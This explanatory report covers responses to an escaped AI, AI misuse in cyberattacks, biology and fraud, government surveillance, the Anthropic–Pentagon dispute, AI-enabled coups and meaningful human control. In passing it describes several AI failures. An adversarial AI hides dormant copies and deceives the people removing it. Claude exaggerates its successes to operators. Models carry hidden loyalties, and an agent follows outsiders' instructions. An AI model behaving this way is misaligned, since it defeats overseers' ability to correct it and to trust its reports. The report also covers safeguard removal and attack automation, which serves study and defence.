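The owners of the affected computers would do most of the removal, with help from security companies. After an accident, switching off the mechanism that let the agents coordinate may be enough. An adversarial system might hide dormant copies on people's own devices and set them to restart when containment ended. It might also deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it. Gruetzemacher would save the hunter/killer AI for this stage, because a shutdown can cut off a system's power or network faster.

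Replacing the affected hardware would make it nearly certain that the AI system was gone, but few governments would accept the cost unless the damage was already close to existential. It would also be hard to prove that no copies remained. Each day without visible activity would add to the pressure to restore normal service, even though an AI system might be inactive only because it was waiting for the restrictions to end.

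### Recovery

Utilities, hospitals, banks and governments would have to repair the damage from both the AI system and the response to it. Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down digital infrastructure for several days would severely disrupt supply chains. He recommends that computers restart and stay in a limited "safe mode" until checks show the threat is gone. Recovery could fail if backups contained copies of the AI system, or if power companies and governments couldn't communicate because they relied on the networks they were trying to repair. Participants in RAND's exercise asked for secure communications and for backup systems for finance, food and health care.

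Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by whether it left people able to change course later. He would consider it inadequate if emergency powers restored electricity quickly but left a few officials or companies with lasting control over it.

### Is this planning too speculative?

A government could reasonably hesitate to spend money preparing for a disaster that has never happened. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology acknowledged that there was no hard evidence yet that people could lose control of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a security priority, but they don't show that the chance is that high. July's breach makes the early stages of such an emergency much less speculative, though a worldwide swarm that survives attempts to remove it is still hypothetical.

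China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The American think tank CNAS (2025) argues that because the scenarios are uncertain, policymakers must be well informed and the response must be fast. That uncertainty is a reason to avoid very detailed plans for one imagined disaster, but not to avoid preparing.

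Many of the most useful preparations would help even if no AI system ever escaped. In November 2026, British hospitals with good paper procedures would have coped better with Microsoft's email failure, and a well-isolated backup line might have prevented the disruption to American air traffic. Reserve power and emergency water supplies also help after storms and ordinary cyberattacks. A country that spent $10 billion a year on these measures and saved $8 billion in ordinary failures would benefit overall if they also reduced its expected losses from AI emergencies by more than $2 billion a year, a fifth of the cost.

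*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if hospitals and food supplies can withstand it. That resilience might also make them more willing to order an unnecessary shutdown.

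Fleets of hunter/killer AI would be useful only if an AI system were out of control, and they could cause an emergency of their own. Remote switches on robots and factories might help in other crises, but a hostile government or criminal could use them too, and some participants in RAND's exercise worried about their effects on security and civil rights. Circuit breakers and manual controls at power stations are a better starting point, because engineers understand them and already use similar devices.

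Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, since it doesn't require anyone to give up a more capable model. He also reports that no country has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Spending to prepare for a disaster that may never come is unpopular, even when the disaster has nothing to do with AI.

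## How could individuals and small groups misuse AI?

In a case of misuse, an AI system follows the orders of someone who uses it to do harm, whereas circuit breakers and shutdown orders are for systems that have stopped obeying people. People committed fraud, broke into computers and spread lies long before AI existed, so the added danger depends on how much more they can do with it.

### Uplift

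Uplift is the difference AI makes to what a person can do. The fair comparison is with what the same person could do with a search engine and plenty of time, because much of what a model will explain is also in textbooks and videos. If 2% of people can complete a task with a search engine and 3% can with AI, the uplift is one percentage point, or a factor of 1.5.

Uplift to novices increases the number of people who can do harm, while uplift to experts increases what a few capable people can do. Suppose 10,000 novices each have a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out some attack, so one succeeds on average. If AI triples their chances, an average of three succeed, though nearly all still fail. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of success for each of 20 experts from 10% to 15%, so their average number of successes rises from two to three. AI has added two successful attacks by novices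 and one by experts, but an expert's attack may do far more damage.

AI can also do the work for people who already have the knowledge they need. A criminal who wants 24 human assistants has to find, pay and trust them, and any one of them may go to the police. Starting 24 copies of an AI agent takes minutes. If each copy works for four hours and then needs ten minutes of attention, one person can keep all 24 busy.

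### Cyberattacks

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the break-in and the choice of what to steal. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

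Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into about one target in six. Claude also exaggerated its successes, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it reported.

Security researchers criticised the account, partly because Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check it. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing to have powerful models and to be good at detecting misuse. The 80–90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, not how much more the group could do with AI than without it. The group relied mostly on standard security tools, which automated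 many of the routine steps of an intrusion before AI agents existed.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to mount similar attacks. The campaign is weak evidence for that, since the group behind it had plenty of resources and built its own software to coordinate the agents. But somebody only has to build such software once, and by 2026 anyone could download something similar.

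Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single French-speaking activist who used such software against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, a better rate than GTG-1002 probably achieved, and took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so other Anthropic customers paid for it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) highlights a group, including two Chinese undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

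Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. They also lack a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 14 organisations would have been compromised without AI. The activist helped to develop a new method of attack, which may be a sign of considerable skill.

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool that a developer had released in July for authorised security testing. ARTEX is a control program like the one in the wholesaler's agent. It turns a plain-language goal into commands, using whichever company's model the user prefers. The FBI found that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). The FBI also said that people with little technical skill could use the tool to attack several targets at once. Attackers had taken the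 personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

Some of the larger figures in the coverage of ARTEX are uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says an attack on users of ConnectWise, a backup service, gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The FBI's public post, quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), mentions only attempts to log in to them. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that this doesn't establish how many belonged to criminals.

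Not all the attackers were amateurs. Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for ARTEX campaigns against hundreds of organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI sounds alarm over AI hacking tool* (2026). Groups with state links now use a tool that anyone can download, which is good evidence that small groups have access to serious capabilities. The FBI's statement about unskilled users concerns what the tool makes possible, and the published accounts don't include the number of novices who have succeeded with it.

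### Biology

A randomised trial is a much better way to measure uplift than a collection of cases. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) were switched off.

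Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, that difference means very little. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in that chance to more than a doubling.

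The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group.

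The AI group did get further, with more people than the other group completing each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells, the one task where the researchers could test this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That makes sense if much of the difficulty is in handling equipment and recognising healthy cells, which are easier to learn by watching somebody.

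Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is decent evidence that those models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer rule this out for its current models. The company also describes five cases in which working scientists, some with state or military connections, used Claude for research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. It does not claim that any of them intended harm.

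In one case, older models gave a bird flu researcher what Anthropic considered mainly clerical help. In another, the newer Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The cases show that experts want this help enough to hide who they are, and that it saves them time, but not that AI enabled any of them to make something they otherwise couldn't. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Hong and colleagues, who studied novices rather than experts.

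### Persuasion and fraud

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

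The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

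In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and a conversation with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at telling which conversations contained them, so a swindler could use AI to persuade people with invented facts.

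Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading limits what a propagandist can achieve with one conversation, but a scammer only needs to be convincing until the victim sends the money.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test fraud, though. Their participants were paid to hold conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes in the opinion experiments, and the money went to a well-known charity. People may be much warier when a stranger asks for their savings. A swindler also has to reach them first. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which attracted hardly any real readers.

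AI may help fraudsters more by providing cheap labour than by writing persuasively. A human swindler can hold only a few conversations at once, while copies of a model can hold thousands, so even a very low success rate may be profitable. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon reported that attackers using ARTEX had tried to pass cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks with live deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice.

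### What stops misuse, and what open weights remove

A company that runs a model on its own servers has several ways to stop people from misusing it. Most of them work only if users have to go through the company to reach the model, so they stop working once anyone can download the weights.

| Safeguard | On the provider's servers | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Users can cheaply remove this training |
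| Classifiers | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs the model can leave the program out |
| Account checks and bans | The provider checks who its customers are and shuts out abusers | There is no account to check or close |
| Monitoring | The provider looks for suspicious patterns across conversations | The developer can't see the conversations |
| Limited release | Only approved users get the riskiest abilities | Approval means nothing once the file is public |

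These safeguards catch a lot of misuse, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But they work best against people who are careless or open about their aims. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from a maker of spying software, but was less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. Bans often don't last. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform serving virologists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, the operator was back within days. Stolen keys are also hard to detect, because the thief's requests appear to come from the customer who owns the key.

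Using several safeguards together helps, though less than their individual success rates suggest. If refusals and monitoring each stopped 90% of harmful requests and failed independently, only 1% would get through. But someone who hides their purpose well enough to fool the model has probably made the misuse harder to detect through monitoring too.

Misuse is especially hard to prevent in biology because a request that could help someone make a weapon may also come from someone designing a drug. Anthropic's classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest models but barely hindered two projects on toxins, because the company had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons. It concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is to limit them to approved users. That seems right for the most dangerous work, but small laboratories may struggle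 to get approval, and a private company would be deciding whose research deserves it.

Attackers are already choosing models with fewer safeguards. The FBI found that they mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards against this kind of use. ARTEX normally sends its requests to a provider, so DeepSeek could ban these users. But DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so a banned user with suitable hardware could still run a copy. ARTEX itself has been just as hard to recall. Its developer took it offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating.

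A provider's safeguards can delay misuse for longer when open models are further behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that gap at four to eight months in 2025. It may be smaller for cyberattacks. Open Source For You's *FBI Flags Open Source AI As Emerging Cyber Threat* reports the FBI's view that open models increasingly match the leading ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. The average gap also matters less to a criminal than whether an open model is good enough for the job.

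Some protections can survive the release of a model's weights. A developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data, which is harder for users to undo than training the model to refuse. Filtering the data this way does little to prevent hacking, because hacking mostly takes ordinary programming skills.

### The defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. The Blaze reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose early partners included JPMorgan Chase, used the Mythos model to find thousands of serious flaws, and that OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Defenders have advantages over attackers because they can examine their own source code, get restricted models first, and protect every user of a program with one repair. Open models also help defenders, since a hospital can use one to test its systems without telling another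 company where they are weak.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until people install the fix, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a hospital takes 14 days to install one. If attackers need 10 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, they have four days in which to attack. If AI cuts their preparation to one day, they have 13 days. Installing the fix within two days would then leave them only one day.

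Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cybersecurity therefore depends less on who has the better model than on how quickly ordinary organisations can fix the flaws that models find. Large technology companies may well gain an advantage over attackers. But the FBI says ARTEX is particularly effective against old and overlooked systems, such as supplier portals. Many of these systems belong to organisations that have few security staff, and some of those organisations no longer have anyone who can repair them.

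Defence is harder outside software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, so preventing access to dangerous abilities matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. The most useful defence against fraud may be to delay large or unusual payments, so that the victim has time to talk to someone else before the money is gone.

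## How could governments misuse AI?

A government can do anything with AI that a criminal can, and it also has police, prisons and the legal power to demand data from companies. Until now, using those powers against a whole population has required many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million.

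People who do this work can refuse, or tell outsiders about it. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, and the security forces waiting for them did not intervene.

Suppose an illegal government operation needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only ten people remain, that chance rises to about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, since fear can silence all of them and one refusal can encourage others. Many repressive governments have also had no trouble finding loyal staff. Still, a smaller staff means fewer people who could expose the operation.

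An AI system can also refuse orders if its developer trained it to. But copies of a model share their training, so they will tend to all refuse or all obey the same order. Whether refusals can stop a government therefore depends largely on who trains the model and whether the government can get another one that obeys.

### The cost of reading everything

Suppose ten million people each produce 10,000 words a day in messages, posts and calls. Models process text as tokens, or word pieces, and English averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so these 100 billion words come to about 130 billion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, a government could use a model to read all of it for about $13,000 a day.

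In August 2025, OpenAI charged 5 cents per million tokens read by the smallest version of GPT-5 and $1.25 for the full version. At those prices, processing each day's text would cost $6,500 or $162,500. The higher figure is about $6 per person per year. Human readers, at 250 words a minute, would need 6.7 million hours to read each day's text, which is full-time work for more than 800,000 people.

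These figures leave out collection, which may be the hardest part. The government has to make phone companies and app makers hand over people's conversations, or break into phones when messages are encrypted. It still misses conversations that no device records. Storing text is easy, since 100 billion words take up roughly 600 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. Sound and video take up far more space and cost more to process.

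Errors also take a lot of work to sort out. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people are organising protests, and the software flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and almost 100,000 other people. If an officer spent half an hour on each case, one day's list would take about 6,300 officers a full day to check. A government that wants to frighten people might skip the checking, because the fear of a mistaken arrest also keeps people quiet.

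Arresting the people on the list may take many police officers, but in a country with digital records, a few officials might be able to block their train tickets or bank accounts just by changing a database.

### What governments are known to have done

Some of the most detailed public evidence concerns China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign.

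The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. The tactics included forging documents and filing false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts suspended. The operators ran Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI found posts online that matched some of this, but much of the description comes only from the user, and officials may exaggerate when reporting to their superiors. The posts against Takaichi reached almost nobody. On the art site Pixiv, the most popular meme OpenAI recorded had 108 views.

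The case proves that people connected with the Chinese state use AI in campaigns against critics, but not that AI made the campaigns effective or replaced many of the staff. The operation was discovered because somebody pasted its reports into an American company's product. A fully automated operation, or one that used only models running on its own computers, might have stayed hidden.

The evidence on surveillance is weaker, because the following two cases show what somebody wanted to build or sell rather than a system in use. OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a warning system about Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The system would analyse their travel and police records, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Another user was designing advertising for a tool to scan six social media platforms for political,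 ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used this tool.

OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main channel on the messaging app Telegram. One user drafted plans for covert interference in African politics, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried them out. The same user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, but generating posts easily didn't guarantee them an audience. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for one of them, while an account with 827 followers got 57 views for another.

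US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. None of these accounts shows a US agency using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

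That absence is weak evidence, because Anthropic can't see what the defence department asks Claude to do. OpenAI's reports are similarly limited, since they cover only people who used its products.

### Faster decisions in war

Armed forces use AI to search for targets in more images and messages than analysts could review. A person may still have to approve each strike, but the approval can become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing anonymous intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database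 for analysts.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the American military has given a similar assurance that people make the final decisions. How much this protects anyone depends on how much time those people have to decide and what other information they can check.

Armies also have a reason to give people less time to decide whether to fire. If one side's weapons react within seconds, the other side may lose its weapons while an officer thinks, so both may delegate the decision to software even if neither wants to. Delegation is easiest to justify when the target is an incoming missile. For decades, warships have had guns that can fire at missiles automatically, because a crew may be too slow to save the ship. Choosing which people to kill requires much more judgement, though supporters of autonomous weapons argue that software doesn't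 panic or seek revenge.

A fast decision based on a false alarm could start a war. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An automatic system would have caught the error only if its designers had anticipated that possibility.

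If both sides in a crisis automate their responses, each will treat the other's reactions as new evidence of an attack, much as trading programs reacted to one another in the flash crash of 2010. Rivera and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having five language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five models escalated some of the crises, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a simulation can't show how often officers would follow a model's advice. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but many earlier decisions can escalate a crisis to that point.

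### Anthropic and the US defence department

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

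The department argued that elected leaders and the armed forces, not a supplier, decide how to fight within the law. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Senior official Emil Michael said Anthropic's executives had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The department also feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused a task during an operation.

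Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers when they would have needed a warrant to demand similar records from a phone company. A model could combine many such purchases, each of which might be lawful, into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

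On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous, even though the second implied that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department excluded Anthropic under two laws.

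Courts have split over these exclusions. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. It also struck down the exclusion under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion 2–1 (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The second law covers risks from "any person" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*), so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice.

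Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The California court, however, said that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also said that an Anthropic executive had raised a question about an operation, but that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

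The government no longer claims that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It still worries that Anthropic's training might make Claude refuse a task. Any model's behaviour is hard to predict, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in that respect than its competitors. The department can reasonably decline to buy a tool that might refuse an order, and Anthropic doesn't dispute its right to choose another supplier. But excluding the company from other defence contractors' work is a much heavier penalty.

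In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not announced a decision. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that the full court would take the case. The prediction rests on a small sample of three earlier cases in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. The second exclusion stays in force until a court or the department changes it.

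The dispute shows how little one supplier can do to restrain a government. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in a contract, and the company could neither detect a breach nor switch Claude off. Hegseth also told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Another weakness is that voters can't remove the people who set a supplier's restrictions. Governments can also pressure companies in other ways, such as by abusing a legal power to shut down AI systems.

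### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. Today a coup needs some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. Their argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They acknowledge that experts disagree about whether and when such AI will exist, though many researchers and industry leaders thought in 2025 that it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They claim only that this is probable enough to be worth studying now.

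One danger is that AI systems become openly loyal to a leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If their designers don't specify what happens when an order is illegal, the robots might carry it out. This could happen even if nobody plans a coup, because leaders like obedient systems and a war may leave no time to argue about the details.

A system could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to the generation after that. By the time an army bought and tested such a system, the loyalty might be several generations old. Davidson and colleagues say today's methods for making a model deceptive are basic and easy to discover. Hidden loyalties may become harder to find if auditors lack models as good as the company's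 or enough access to its training data.

The remaining danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to models much stronger than anyone else's. They could use them to design weapons without relying on employees who might expose the plan, or to hack into an army's existing robots. They could also make other AI systems secretly loyal to them, or persuade others to accept systems that are openly so. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

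Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, let independent teams check the models for hidden loyalties, and apply security rules to their own executives. They also think several independent groups should have access to the strongest models. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power.

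Buying AI systems from three suppliers helps only if two honest systems would stop a disloyal third, and the honest systems may act too late if a few battalions can be enough for a coup. Sharing the strongest models also makes theft and criminal misuse more likely, so only a small number of groups can have access. Training a military model to refuse illegal orders may be the most valuable safeguard, but someone has to decide which orders count as illegal. In September, the appeals court in Washington accepted a model's possible refusals as a ground for excluding its developer, so a supplier that trains its models this way could lose its contracts.

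Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove the safeguards, but reply that leaders may be less likely to attempt a coup if they never see a clear opportunity. A coup would also be risky for the plotters, because a misaligned AI system that seized power for them might keep it.

The argument is speculative about both the technology and its timing. Its claim that rulers depend on people is better supported, since even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers. If machines could do all that work, strikes and refusals to obey would be much less effective.

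### Do the old checks still work?

Elections, courts, budgets and staff still restrain many governments. Each of these restraints depends on particular people, some of whom AI could replace more easily than others.

| Check | People it depends on | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Opposition organisers, vote counters, soldiers who accept the result | Surveillance could find organisers early, and robots could replace soldiers |
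| Courts | Judges, and officials who carry out their rulings | Systems loyal to a leader could replace the officials |
| Budgets | Legislators, auditors, taxpayers | Surveillance could become too cheap for a budget vote to stop |
| Staff | Analysts, police, soldiers, civil servants | Software could do much of the work of people who might refuse or leak |

The Anthropic dispute is evidence that courts still work. A judge ruled against the president on a matter of national security, and the government argued its case instead of ignoring the court. But the ruling came six months after the order. Several agencies had begun cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post, and others followed within a week. Their staff mostly complied, as one would expect when told to change software suppliers. The possibility of refusal matters much more when the order is to fire on a crowd.

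Legislators have less control over cheap projects than expensive ones. Paying 800,000 human readers would require a large and visible budget, whereas spending $6,500 a day on AI could go unnoticed among an office's software expenses. Large data centres are harder to hide, so legislators could more easily limit a government that wanted to train its own leading model than one that only wanted to run a small one.

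Before automating a job, a government could ask whose cooperation an illegal order would need and how many of those people would remain afterwards. Replacing the clerks who summarise planning applications probably removes very little protection against such orders. Software that replaced the officers who approve wiretaps or the soldiers who guard parliament would remove much more, even if it did the daily work better.

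## What does meaningful human control require in practice?

Keeping a person in an automated process protects very little if that person approves whatever the software proposes. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons in which governments promised human control without saying what it meant. In 2013 a British defence minister promised that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal.

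*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that a promise of human control rules out very little, because somebody sets some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group wanted people to control each attack. The planners would need to know why a system had suggested a target and what the attack would probably do. A person would have to take a deliberate step to start it, and the people involved would be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

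As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, many people shortened it to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon, over some of its functions, or over each attack. The phrase is also ambiguous when applied to AI agents. A company may control an agent as a whole, because it can switch the agent off, without controlling the individual payments the agent makes.

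### Reasons and responsibility

The most influential philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. It extends this theory to decisions people make through machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

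The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. An agent that researchers trained to collect a coin did well until they moved the coin.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody would then meet the condition, even if everyone meant well.

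The furniture wholesaler could test tracking by changing one fact at a time. If the warehouse records show that a delivery never arrived, the agent should withhold payment. If the finance director disputes a bill, the agent should wait, even when the supplier's own agent sends it urgent reminders. An agent that paid every invoice with a valid order number might appear to work perfectly for months and still fail both tests. Because the wholesaler's agent reads messages from outsiders, it might also act on a stranger's reasons instead of the company's.

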